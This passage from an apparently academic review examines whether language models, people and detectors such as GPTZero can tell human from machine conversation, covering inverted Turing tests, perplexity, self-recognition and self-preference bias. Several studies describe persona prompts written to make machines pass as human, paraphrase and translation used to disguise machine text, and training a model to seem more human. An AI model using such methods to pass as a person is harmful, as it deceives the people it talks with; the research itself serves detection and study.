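The human score of 54.6 per cent is only just better than chance, but the interrogators had a different task from the models. They chose the questions and had to keep up two conversations under a time limit, while the models read the finished transcripts. The 2025 replication found little difference between asking the questions and reading the transcripts, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between people and the best models. Nearly half of the machine witnesses also had a persona prompt written to fool people.

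People did no better in a three-party test in Finland, where the researchers had expected a language model to struggle with colloquial Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 judges questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2, which matched the length of its answers to the human's. Of the judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

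The Finnish judges also explained their verdict after each question, and the researchers sorted the explanations by the kind of evidence used. They scored each kind by subtracting the share of wrong verdicts from the share of right ones. Verdicts based on language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors, scored −0.35, so judges who reasoned as Ruth does were wrong much more often than right. Verdicts based on signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes, scored 0.14. Verdicts based on what language models can and can't do scored 0.29, but these were few and the result fell just short of statistical significance. The study is small, and the two researchers agreed only moderately when they first sorted the explanations. It suggests that Omar's approach works somewhat better than Ruth's against a machine that writes casually, though neither works well.

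The best judges in the benchmark fail Watt's condition because they catch machines that people miss. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 434 pairs and the interrogators about 304, so they must have given different verdicts on at least 130 of the 557. GPT-5.4-mini was much closer to the human average, at 55.1 per cent, but could still have differed from the interrogators on as many as 503 pairs. Hager and colleagues report how accurate the judges were, but not how often they agreed with the interrogators on individual pairs. They also analysed the judges' errors in more detail but did not publish a list of exploitable cues, in case developers tuned their models to the benchmark.

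A language model that scores well above people can't have learned only to give the verdicts people would give, since a perfect copy of the interrogators would have scored 54.6 per cent. The transcripts must therefore contain evidence that Opus uses and the interrogators missed. It might be evidence about what a person would remember or want, but a habit of wording that people don't notice, or familiarity with the witness models' writing, would raise the score just as well.

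### Preferences that forced choice leaves in place

When a judge compares one human text with one machine text, it can't favour the answer "human", but it can still favour whichever text comes first. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured this bias by showing each pair in both orders. Instead of conversations, they used short written answers from the Strange Stories test, in which the reader explains, for example, why a character lied or said something ironic. They kept only correct answers, so that no judge could spot the machine by its mistakes about mental states. Judges had to pick the human's answer half the time and the machine's the other half. More than 3,800 people made one judgment each, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the same pairs.

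GPT-4 tended to pick the answer in first position. It did better than chance when asked which answer came from a machine (d′ = 0.79), but much worse than chance when asked which came from a human (d′ = −1.11). In both cases it tended to choose the longer answer, which helped it on the first question and hurt it on the second because the machine's answers were usually longer.

A judge with a settled idea of how humans and machines differ should give consistent answers whether asked to identify the human or the machine. GPT-4 did not, and an experimenter who had asked only for the machine would have missed this. Inverse Turing Bench's judges are asked only to identify the human, so it would be worth asking them to identify the machine as well.

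GPT-5 answered consistently, with a d′ of 2.09 when it looked for the machine and 2.01 when it looked for the human. People judging the same GPT-5 answers reached only 0.77 and 0.27. These figures aren't on the same scale as those for the 2025 transcripts, because here the judge saw two texts at once. Zhao and colleagues also computed d′ from four judgments of each pair in each order, so a flawless judge would score only about 2.6, and GPT-5 was not far from that maximum. But the machine answers came from GPT-5 itself, which Watt's rule against judging one's own kind was meant to prevent.

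This experiment also tested whether judges' explanations match their choices. For each judge, the researchers worked out which features of the text predicted its choices, such as length, punctuation and detail, and compared them with the features it mentioned. GPT-5 named many of the right features but was often wrong about whether they made it more or less likely to choose "human". It described greater detail as a sign of a machine, for example, but tended to judge more detailed text to be human. People's explanations fitted their choices better, even though their choices were less accurate. GPT-4o's explanations in the 2025 replication may be no more reliable than GPT-5's, so we can't tell from them whether it was reasoning like Ruth or like Omar.

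### Judging by ear

People are still clearly better than general-purpose models at telling humans from machines in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to each other and to nine systems that listen and reply aloud, and added dialogues in which synthetic voices read a script. Nearly 400 people judged the recordings in an online game and were right 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models that accept audio averaged 45 per cent, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent.

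These judges heard the dialogues one at a time, and about two thirds of the test recordings contained a machine or a synthetic voice. Answering "machine" every time would have scored 67 per cent, more than any of the nine AI judges. So it is worth repeating the earlier calculation, this time with machines and synthetic voices pooled:

| Judge | Humans called human | Machines called human | Accuracy | d′ |
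|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 26% | 73% | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 35% | 63% | 0.59 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 21% | 57% | −0.41 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 96% | 86% | 41% | 0.72 |

Ranking the models by accuracy is misleading. SeaLLMs-Audio came second of the nine because it called nearly everything a machine, yet it called real people human less often than it called machines human. GPT-4o Audio Preview came seventh in accuracy but had the highest sensitivity (d′). Correcting for bias closed the gap between people and models in the 2025 text study, but here it leaves people well ahead of every AI judge, and seven of the nine have a d′ near or below zero.

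That advantage may have little to do with understanding minds. Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 aspects of human-likeness. The machines came close to humans on logical coherence and on remembering the conversation. Their main failings were in rhythm, stress and emotional expression, along with a tendency to flatter. A listener could detect most of these by ear.

### Judges that ask the questions

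In all these experiments, the judge could not control what the witness talked about. A judge that understands people might do better if it could choose questions that people and machines would answer differently. The preprint *When machines judge humanness* tested seven language models as judges that could ask their own questions, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each could ask a hidden participant, either a person or another language model, up to ten questions before giving a verdict.

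The judges asked much the same questions Omar might have asked. Emotions were the most common theme, at 14 per cent, followed by memory at 13 per cent. The judges' reasons mostly concerned similar things, such as whether the participant's personality seemed authentic or its emotions real. Yet in 238 tests they identified a machine as a machine only three times. On average, they gave the machines an 88 per cent probability of being human and the humans 78 per cent.

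A bias towards answering "human" can't explain that result, because it would raise both figures without putting the machines ahead. The judges found the machines' answers about feelings and memories more convincing than the people's. The label-association explanation would predict this, since a language model can describe a treasured memory in the words people usually use for one, while a real person may answer briefly or say that nothing comes to mind. Or the judges may have had some model of human minds, but one based too closely on how people write about themselves. All seven judges are older than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so we can't infer from this result how the best readers in Inverse Turing Bench would do as interrogators.

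## How far wording and style alone can go

GPTZero, a commercial detector that nobody credits with a model of human minds, has the highest score on Inverse Turing Bench. It chose the right witness in 89.4 per cent of the pairs, over eleven points more than Claude Opus 4.6. Hager and colleagues tried three other simple programs on the same transcripts, with very different results.

| Program | What it goes by | Accuracy |
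|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Patterns learned from millions of labelled documents | 89.4% |
| DistilBERT | Patterns learned from the benchmark's own dialogues | 78.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Which words the witness uses, and how often | 47.0% |
| DetectGPT | How probable the text is for a small language model | 46.3% |

### How the programs work

The word-frequency classifier gives each word in a witness's messages a weight, known as TF-IDF:

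weight = (number of times the word occurs in the dialogue) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of dialogues and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every dialogue gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is 0, while a rare word that one witness keeps using gets a high weight. From labelled dialogues, the classifier learns which words go with humans and which with machines. It ignores their order. Its score was no better than guessing, so it found no list of telltale words that separates the two. This tells us little about Ruth's rule, though, because programs of this kind usually discard capitals and punctuation before they count.

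DistilBERT is a smaller copy of BERT, an older language model that takes account of each word's context. Hager and colleagues trained it on nine tenths of the labelled dialogues, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every dialogue had been used for testing. It did as well as Opus, which was given no labelled examples. Hager and colleagues conclude that the dialogues contain patterns that word counts miss. But the comparison with the word-frequency classifier isn't quite fair, because that classifier was given only the witness's lines, while DistilBERT was also given the interrogator's. An interrogator who has begun to suspect a machine may write differently, and DistilBERT could have learned to use that difference.

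DetectGPT needs no labelled examples. It makes small changes to a text that preserve the meaning, and computes

D = log p(original) − average log p(changed versions),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. A language model tends to write what it finds probable, so nearly any change to its own text makes the text less probable, and D is large. People's wording is less close to such a peak, so changing it matters less. Of the two dialogues, DetectGPT takes the one with the larger D to be the machine's.

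This method once worked very well. *Survey on Plagiarism Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that DetectGPT originally achieved an *AUC* of 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The benchmark's forced choice measures nearly the same thing, and there DetectGPT was right 46 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that Hager and colleagues computed the probabilities with OPT-125M, an old model with 125 million weights. One of the witnesses was a LLaMA model with 405 billion weights, which may assign quite different probabilities to the same text. The witnesses' messages were also very short, so the method had little text to analyse.

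### What kind of detector GPTZero is

The common description of GPTZero as another detector that relies on how probable a text is for a language model seems to be out of date. Hager and colleagues, for example, call it "token-probability-based". According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero used a version of GPT-2 to measure how unpredictable a text was and how much this varied from sentence to sentence. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) still explains GPTZero by these two measures, but also classes it as a detector trained on examples.

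The company's own paper, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), instead describes a deep network trained on labelled human and machine texts. They say they chose this design because it was more accurate than methods based on a probability score, at least on text like its training data. They keep the architecture secret, so token probabilities may still play some part. But the training database holds more than 28 million documents, so GPTZero is not the "simple statistical model" that Hager and colleagues call it elsewhere.

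The developers also found a pattern like Ruth's rule in their data. In one collection of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lower case, while the machine texts had proper capitals. A network trained on these papers could have learned that lower case means human, so the developers removed such giveaways before training. They also trained GPTZero on machine text that other programs had disguised, for example by paraphrasing it or translating it through up to four languages. In the company's own test on 1,000 disguised texts, GPTZero caught 93.5 per cent, and two competing detectors caught 57.3 and 49.7 per cent.

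GPTZero's training also had gaps, since the roughly 32,000 conversations in the database all came from machines. Adam and colleagues also warn that it may do poorly on text from weaker, older models such as GPT-2. When it judged the benchmark's dialogues one at a time, it classified 77.4 per cent of them correctly. In the forced choice, it only had to give the human's dialogue a higher probability of being human than the machine's.

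### Persona prompts and Eliza

GPTZero and the language models fail on different witnesses. When the machine had no persona prompt, Opus 4.6 was right 95.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 93.4 per cent and the live interrogators 68.5 per cent. When it had one, Opus 4.6 fell to 59.0 per cent and GPT-5.5 to 57.6 per cent, both still slightly above chance, while the interrogators fell to 39.9 per cent, well below it. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed.

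The order was reversed for Eliza, which Opus and GPT-5.5 identified as the machine every time and GPTZero in only 36 of 61 pairs. In the remaining pairs, where the machine witness was always a language model, GPTZero was right 93 per cent of the time.

The familiarity explanation fits both GPTZero's steady performance against persona prompts and its failure with Eliza. A language model given a persona prompt still produces language-model text, and GPTZero had learned from a great deal of such text, some of it disguised. Hager and colleagues say GPTZero is better described as a detector of language models than of AI.

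Opus's results are harder to interpret. If it recognised machine text as GPTZero does, the persona prompt should not have lowered its score by 37 points. It might still be familiar with the polished prose that chatbots write by default, which the prompt removes. The drop is also consistent with judging by style, since the prompt forbids full stops and apostrophes and asks for slang and very short replies. A judge that associates casual words with people would be fooled too.

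But a judge with a model of human minds might also be fooled, because the prompt changes much more than spelling. It includes instructions to be subdued and not to try very hard to seem human, along with recent news, the most popular songs of the moment and the pay for taking part in the experiment, all of which a real participant might know. If the interrogator asked about the Super Bowl, the machine could give the sort of answer Omar would expect from a person. Because the prompt changed style and content together, we can't tell from the drop which of them Opus relied on. Separating the two would require testing casual and formal versions of the same replies.

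Opus's accuracy ranged from 59 to 86 per cent across conversations of different lengths, with no steady rise as they got longer. Such a rise might be expected if Opus gradually built up a picture of the witness. This is weak evidence either way, because few conversations were very long and the mix of witnesses varied with length.

The perfect scores against Eliza are even less informative, because all four explanations predict that Opus would catch it. Eliza has an odd style, it is famous, no plausible person would talk the way it does for five minutes, and a language model's training text will include many statements that Eliza is a machine. An obscure program that used Eliza's method with an unfamiliar script would make a better test.

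### Whether a mindless success discredits the test

Hager and colleagues write that if GPTZero can tell humans from machines without a model of minds, this raises questions about whether the inverted Turing test is a valid test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states and predict behaviour from them. French made the same objection with an imaginary program, but GPTZero is a real one. The objection is also stronger in one respect, because French's program had to ask its own questions, while GPTZero reads ordinary conversations that somebody else held.

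GPTZero's score doesn't show that Opus lacks a model of human minds, because two judges can succeed by different methods. A customs dog and an X-ray machine may find equally many smuggled packages, one by smell and the other by shape. GPTZero and Opus fail in opposite ways, which suggests that they do work differently.

Still, the reply shows only that Opus might have a model of minds. The objection rules out accuracy as the measure, since a judge without such a model can score higher. It is weaker against comparing the cases in which judges fail, because the results with persona prompts and Eliza showed a difference between GPTZero and Opus that their overall scores could not.

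### Noticing the right cues and weighing them wrongly

A language model might also judge badly because it draws the wrong conclusions from the cues it detects. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tested GPT-5 on the same 557 pairs in two ways. They first asked it to identify the human witness in each pair and give three to five reasons. It was right 64.8 per cent of the time. They then condensed its 2,735 reasons into a list of 32 traits of human conversation, such as brief replies, small typos and a willingness to admit ignorance.

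GPT-5 next rated every dialogue separately, from 1 to 5, on each of the traits. A simple formula combined the ratings:

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₃₂a₃₂,

where a₁ is the rating for the first trait, w₁ is the weight of that trait, and b is a constant. A score above zero means "human". Hasan and colleagues let a computer find the weights that best separated humans from machines in part of the data, and tested them on the rest. The formula was right about 77.5 per cent of the dialogues.

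The gap is larger than it appears, because the formula classified one dialogue at a time, while GPT-5 could compare two. Under the signal detection assumptions used earlier, an unbiased judge with 77.5 per cent accuracy on single dialogues would have about 86 per cent accuracy on pairs. GPT-5's ratings therefore contained much more information about who was human than GPT-5 used in its verdicts. The formula's accuracy on single dialogues was also nearly the same as GPTZero's 77.4 per cent.

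A version with only 16 traits did almost as well, at 77.1 per cent. These are some of its weights:

| Trait, as GPT-5 rated it | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | +1.37 |
| Typing errors and uneven punctuation | +0.71 |
| Lower-case texting style | +0.47 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | +0.34 |
| Admitting ignorance | +0.12 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Playful humour | −0.31 |
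| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche references from personal memory | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

GPT-5 had offered all 16 traits as signs of a human, but nine of them have negative weights, so they count towards "machine". Weaker models gained even more from the formula. GPT-OSS:20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 38.7 per cent when it judged the pairs directly and 70.6 per cent when the formula used its ratings. Its direct score is so far below chance that reversing its verdicts would have given 61.3 per cent.

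This comparison is weak evidence that these models notice the right cues but weigh them wrongly. The formula was fitted using the answers to most of the dialogues, while GPT-5 was given none, so the comparison is hardly fair to GPT-5. Some of the weights may also be specific to this collection. The persona prompt told nearly half the machines to use slang, be a bit humorous and ask questions back, and all three traits count towards "machine" in the formula. They might count the other way in a collection without that prompt. A weight also can't be interpreted on its own, because traits such as slang and lower case tend to occur together, and each weight depends on which other traits are in the formula.

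Hasan and colleagues tested the 16-trait formula on different conversations, in which people playing doctors talked about cancer with a human or machine patient. Its scores distinguished the human patients from the machine well, with an AUC of 0.91, but even the humans scored below zero on average, so the cut-off no longer worked. The machine was GPT-3.5, an old model whose replies averaged about 25 words, against 20 for the human patients. Since brevity has the largest weight in the formula, much of its success here may come from reply length.

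Even so, the results show that GPT-5 can meet one condition for a usable model of human minds without meeting another. Its ratings contain information about who is human, but it uses that information poorly when reaching its verdicts. Most of the heavily weighted traits are ones that Ruth would look for.

### Simple judges in other tests

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues found in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* that simple trained judges could tell human responses from machine ones better than people could on several tasks. They compared human and machine image captions, word associations, conversations and answers to some visual tasks. Each judge was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of points. Each point was an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computed to represent a caption, word or sentence.

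This judge correctly identified 72 per cent of the human captions and 83 per cent of the machine ones, compared with 67 and 46 per cent for people. It had no access to the pictures, so it could judge only how a caption was worded, not whether a person looking at the scene would have mentioned the same details. In conversations, it judged single sentences and correctly identified 65 per cent of the human ones and 67 per cent of the machine ones. People who read the whole conversation reached 66 and 47 per cent.

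Much of this advantage came from training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the simple judge only as many labelled examples as people saw in a practice session, people did better than the judge with captions and about equally well with conversations. The judge's accuracy also fell when it was tested on machines absent from its training, and with conversations it then did slightly worse than people. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, was the hardest machine for people to detect and the easiest for the simple judge. Basic statistics such as word length, sentence length and punctuation did not reliably separate humans from machines across the tasks, so the embeddings must have captured subtler differences.

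ChatGPT judged the conversations poorly without a labelled example. With one, it correctly identified 59 per cent of the humans and 56 per cent of the machines. These scores are modest, but they fit the suggestion that language models can notice the cues without knowing whether they indicate a human or a machine. Most of the machines in these tests are old, so the figures may not apply to current models.

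### People's use of cues

People can miss strong evidence in a conversation too. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into online teams of three, some of which included one or two undisclosed AI agents. After working on a task by text chat, the participants said whether each teammate was human or AI. They labelled 32 per cent of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28 per cent of the human ones. This gives a d′ of 0.12, barely distinguishable from zero.

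The researchers then trained a statistical model on features of the messages and tested it on teams it had not seen. In teams of two humans and one AI, it identified the AI 95 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. It did as well without data on reply speed. The AI agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", than the humans, and had a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone.

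People misread some of the evidence. They were less likely to suspect teammates whose language scored as more conversational, although the AI agents scored higher on this measure. They were also more suspicious of quick replies, which did not reliably indicate an AI. Those who suspected a teammate or judged wrongly often mentioned speed, repetition or a scripted feel in their comments.

Even together with the other measured features, these cues predicted people's verdicts only slightly better than chance. The verdicts matched the participants' ratings of humanness and trust somewhat better, but that link was also weak. The participants didn't know during the task that an AI might be present, so unlike people in a Turing test, they had no reason to look for one. The statistical model, by contrast, had learned from labelled examples.

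Hasan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that changing a machine's conversational habits changes how human people judge it to be. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, to prefer dialogues that scored high on their 16-trait formula. The trait that changed most was brief, casual replies. People then chatted with two models at a time, each playing a patient, and said which seemed more human. The trained model won 61.8 per cent of its comparisons, counting ties and partial preferences as fractions of a win, and the original won 53.6 per cent. When asked how they had decided, 22 of 55 participants mentioned brevity.

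By 2024, models could make their writing seem more human on request. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) asked people and GPT-4 to write advice for a friend with relationship problems. They told half the writers that readers would judge whether the advice came from a human or an AI, and asked them to seem human, without hinting how. The instruction made no difference to how human the people's texts seemed, but readers found GPT-4's texts much more human than before. The AUC of the readers' ratings for telling the two apart fell from 0.83 to 0.62.

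GPT-4 must therefore have had some information about what readers take to be human. Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed the texts and concluded that it applied an implicit representation of humanness. It could have done so using only learned associations with the labels "human" and "AI", without a model of how people think, because its training text contains plenty of advice written by people and, presumably, plenty of complaints about how chatbots write.

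In a later experiment, GPT-4o was told to show empathy, meaning to understand the friend's feelings, share them and want to help. Readers found this advice more empathetic than advice written without the instruction, but less human, with average humanness ratings of 2.62 and 3.02 out of 5 respectively. A judge who takes every sign of concern for feelings as evidence of a person would get these texts wrong, and so would a language model that had learned to associate empathy with the word "human".

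## Whether judges recognise familiar machine text

A language model acting as judge could recognise a machine witness by its familiar writing, without using other cues such as empathy or slang. Language models give high probability to text like their own, so another model's prose may be unusually predictable to the judge. The judge may also have been trained on the witness's output, since people post a lot of chatbot text online and often say which chatbot wrote it.

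Developers collect most of a model's training data before the model exists, so the data probably contains few, if any, of its own replies, though it may contain those of its predecessors. If a model recognises its own text when judging it, this is more likely because the text is predictable to it than because the text was in its training data.

### How predictable wording gives a machine away

Suppose the interrogator asks how the concert was. One witness answers "It was really fun" and the other "cold hands mostly tbh". The judge is a language model, so we can look up the probability it gave each word just before reading it. The numbers here are invented.

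| Reply | Probability of each word in turn | Average probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was really fun | 0.5, 0.8, 0.25, 0.625 | 0.5 | 2 |
| cold hands mostly tbh | 0.02, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The average is a geometric mean, which here means multiplying the four probabilities and taking the fourth root. *Perplexity* is 1 divided by that average, or

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T]),

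where T is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability of the first. A perplexity of 10 means that the judge was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. If the machine wrote the first reply, a judge that always blames the reply with the lower perplexity will be right, without any idea why somebody would remember having cold hands.

This rule works much better when the judge has the prompt that produced the text. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, and used each model's perplexity to separate its own summaries from human ones. The AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 when the model was given the prompt and article along with the summary, but between 0.32 and 0.52 when it was given only the summary, which is about chance or worse.

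A judge reading a Turing test transcript sees the interrogator's questions but not the machine's persona prompt. A reply such as "Cold hands mostly tbh" may be quite probable given instructions to write like a bored student, but improbable without them. So a judge that relied on probability should catch machines writing in their usual style and miss many that have a persona. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 showed roughly that pattern.

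Ardoin and colleagues also trained a probe on each model's activations. Even without the prompt, the probe separated the model's summaries from the human ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. The activations therefore carry information about authorship that perplexity doesn't capture. But the probe learned from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the model would use this information if asked who wrote a text.

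### Naming the model behind a reply

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what they call *interlocutor awareness*, a language model's ability to infer the identity and characteristics of whoever it is dealing with. They tested nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral). Each model solved maths and coding problems, summarised news, answered general requests, and responded to political and moral questions. The models then read one another's replies one at a time and chose either the family that had produced each reply or "cannot identify". None of the replies came from people.

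The models seemed to be far better at identifying their own family. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave the right family for all 200 news summaries by GPT models and for only one of the 700 others. But a model that answered "GPT" every time would get almost the same result. Choi and colleagues scored the models by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of a family's replies that the judge attributes to that family, and precision is the share of those attributions that are right. Two of the nine models were GPTs, so always answering "GPT" gives a recall of 1, a precision of 2/9 and an F1 of 0.36. On the news summaries, the GPT models' actual F1 for their own family was 0.36, and so was the Llama models'. Much of this apparent self-recognition may therefore be response bias. Choi and colleagues shuffled the answer options for four of the models and got similar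 scores, but that only rules out a preference for a particular letter. A model could still prefer a particular name.

Choi and colleagues also compared models released before a judge's training data ended with models released later. Judges correctly identified 33.8 per cent of the earlier models and 14.9 per cent of the later ones, a difference the researchers attribute to exposure in training. However, the two groups contain different model families, and some families are easier to name or are guessed more often.

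Choi and colleagues list October 2024 as the end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data, which falls between the releases of GPT-4o-mini in July 2024 and o4-mini in April 2025. Averaged over the six tasks, Claude identified GPT-4o-mini as a GPT 36.5 per cent of the time and o4-mini 22.8 per cent. A general habit of guessing "GPT" can't explain that gap, because it would raise both figures equally. Claude may have seen GPT-4o-mini's text in training, which could explain the gap, but the difference went the other way in two of the six tasks, and o4-mini may just write less like a typical GPT.

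The most useful cues were wording and ways of reasoning for GPT models, and wording for Llama. The values expressed in a reply helped more with Claude than with the other families. DeepSeek R1 correctly attributed one news summary to Claude because of its "extreme formality" and phrases such as "This document summarizes". Llama 3.3 described the same summary as concise and formal, but attributed it to a Llama model. A judge could use all of these cues without a theory of mind, despite the paper's title.

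### Whether models recognise their own writing

The early findings, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) and other later papers, conflicted. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models had some ability to tell their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that further training could make them very good at it. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it tended to prefer it. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a follow-up by Ackerman and Panickssery, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognised its own writing across several kinds of task. The base model, the version not yet trained to be an assistant, did poorly. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also cites a 2024 experiment by Davidson and colleagues, in which models showed no consistent self-recognition and instead picked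 the answer they judged best.

In a larger test, *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence against self-recognition. They had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write 100 texts each at two lengths. Every model then said whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time, but the models averaged 82.1 per cent on texts of about 100 words and 72.3 per cent on texts of about 500. This doesn't by itself prove that they couldn't recognise their own writing at all, since any model that often answers "yes" will score below 90 per cent. A second task gave clearer evidence, because when the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right only 10 or 11 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give.

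Their guesses were far from random, though. On the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of them named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 per cent of the texts. The reasoning that some models wrote out shows that they favoured these names because they associated good writing with the most famous models. GPT-5 attributed a phrase of the form "not merely X but Y" to Claude, but it was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the test. This resembles the label-association explanation, except that the labels are the names of models. Such mistakes would not affect an inverted Turing test, because a judge that mistakes Gemini for Claude still answers "machine".

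Models may also react to their own text without being able to identify it as theirs. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the *entropy* of models' predictions, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the probability p of every possible next token. Entropy is near zero when a model is almost certain of the next token. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, even when all five used a pirate persona for both writing and reading.

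This effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is equivalent to going from three equally likely words to two. The one base model in the cross-model comparison didn't show the effect. Models could also report when someone else had written the start of their reply, but G. and Lindsey found that they did this through a different internal mechanism. So a judge whose predictions become more certain on familiar text won't necessarily use that certainty in its verdict.

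Models may recognise the usual voice of an AI assistant more than their own work. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct several kinds of one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each, and asked who had written them. The model gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. But the probability was about as high for summaries by its own base model. G. then had the same model write summaries as various characters. When it judged these without playing a character itself, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate.

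The model also did not identify famous human texts, such as the Declaration of Independence, as its own, even though they were highly predictable to it. Its judgments therefore can't depend on predictability alone. Presumably it had also learned who wrote the Declaration.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks were different. Bai and colleagues asked models to tell their own prose from that of nine other assistants, which is hard if the assistants all sound alike. G.'s model had the much easier task of telling an assistant's prose from a journalist's. An inverted Turing test is more like the second task, so the failures Bai and colleagues found are poor evidence against the familiarity explanation.

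### A taste for probable text

When models grade answers for quality, they often favour their own, and predictability may be part of the reason. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that nearly all the models tested gave better marks to more predictable answers (those with lower perplexity), whether or not they had written them. Later work suggests that predictability is not a full explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own output among the most predictable answers. On a measure where 1 means no favouritism, they scored 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation (about −0.3 to −0.4) between perplexity and a judge's preferences when it compared answers in different languages.

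A judge can like a text without thinking that a machine wrote it. It might even decide that the more familiar of two witnesses is the human because those replies seem more natural. This could produce a score well below chance, like GPT-3.5's on Inverse Turing Bench.

### Judges newer than their witnesses

As Hager and colleagues point out, the best language models on that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, are newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on their output. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 and two of the witnesses, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. None of the witnesses came from the developer of Opus, yet Opus scored slightly higher. A judge therefore does not need to share a developer with the witness to score well, though exposure to the witnesses' output could still have helped both judges.

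Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.6 are also newer than the witnesses, but neither beat guessing, so being newer is not enough. The 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older than every witness except Eliza, failed too. This could be because they had no opportunity to read the newer witnesses' output, or because they are much weaker models than Opus.

Two experiments in which models judged their own text provide a little more evidence. GPT-4o nearly always judged its own casual persona to be human, much as Llama judged that the pirate's summaries were not its own. GPT-5 was very good at identifying its own explanations of short stories, which it presumably wrote without a persona. It almost certainly had not seen those explanations in training, so a judge can succeed without having seen the witness's output before. GPT-5 may still have succeeded because the text was predictable.

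If a judge did just as well against machines that were newer than itself and came from other developers, that would be evidence against familiarity as the explanation for its success. For example, if it were right about 78 per cent of pairs with older machines and 77 per cent with these newer ones, exposure to the machines' output couldn't explain much of its accuracy. A fall to 55 per cent would be harder to interpret, because newer machines may be better at imitating people. To check, the experimenter could give the same pairs to a more recent judge of similar ability that might have read the newer machines' output. If its accuracy fell by as much, the newer machines would probably be harder for any judge to detect.

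A judge that identified new and familiar chatbots equally well might still be relying on familiarity. New chatbots learn partly from text that older ones wrote, so the judge might recognise the general style of a chatbot it had never encountered. Ruling this out would require testing the judge on a new machine that doesn't write like a chatbot.

Hager and colleagues leave tests on contemporary systems, within and across families, to future work. The before-and-after comparison by Choi and colleagues is a partial substitute. Their judges were less accurate on newer models, which would be expected if recognition depends on exposure to a model's text. But the judges had to name a model family, and a judge that can't tell o4-mini's text from Claude's may still recognise both as machine-written.

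## Whether models can predict what people think and do

A language model with a usable model of human minds should be able to tell people from machines and also predict what a person will believe, say or choose. Psychologists were testing children's ability to make such predictions long before language models existed, and since 2023 researchers have given the same tests to many language models.

### The false-belief test

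In a typical story, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. She reads the label, and a child is asked what she thinks is in the bag. The correct answer is chocolate. A child who says "popcorn" has reported what is in the bag instead of what Sam believes. The belief has to be false for the test to work, because if the label were right, a child could ignore Sam and still answer correctly.

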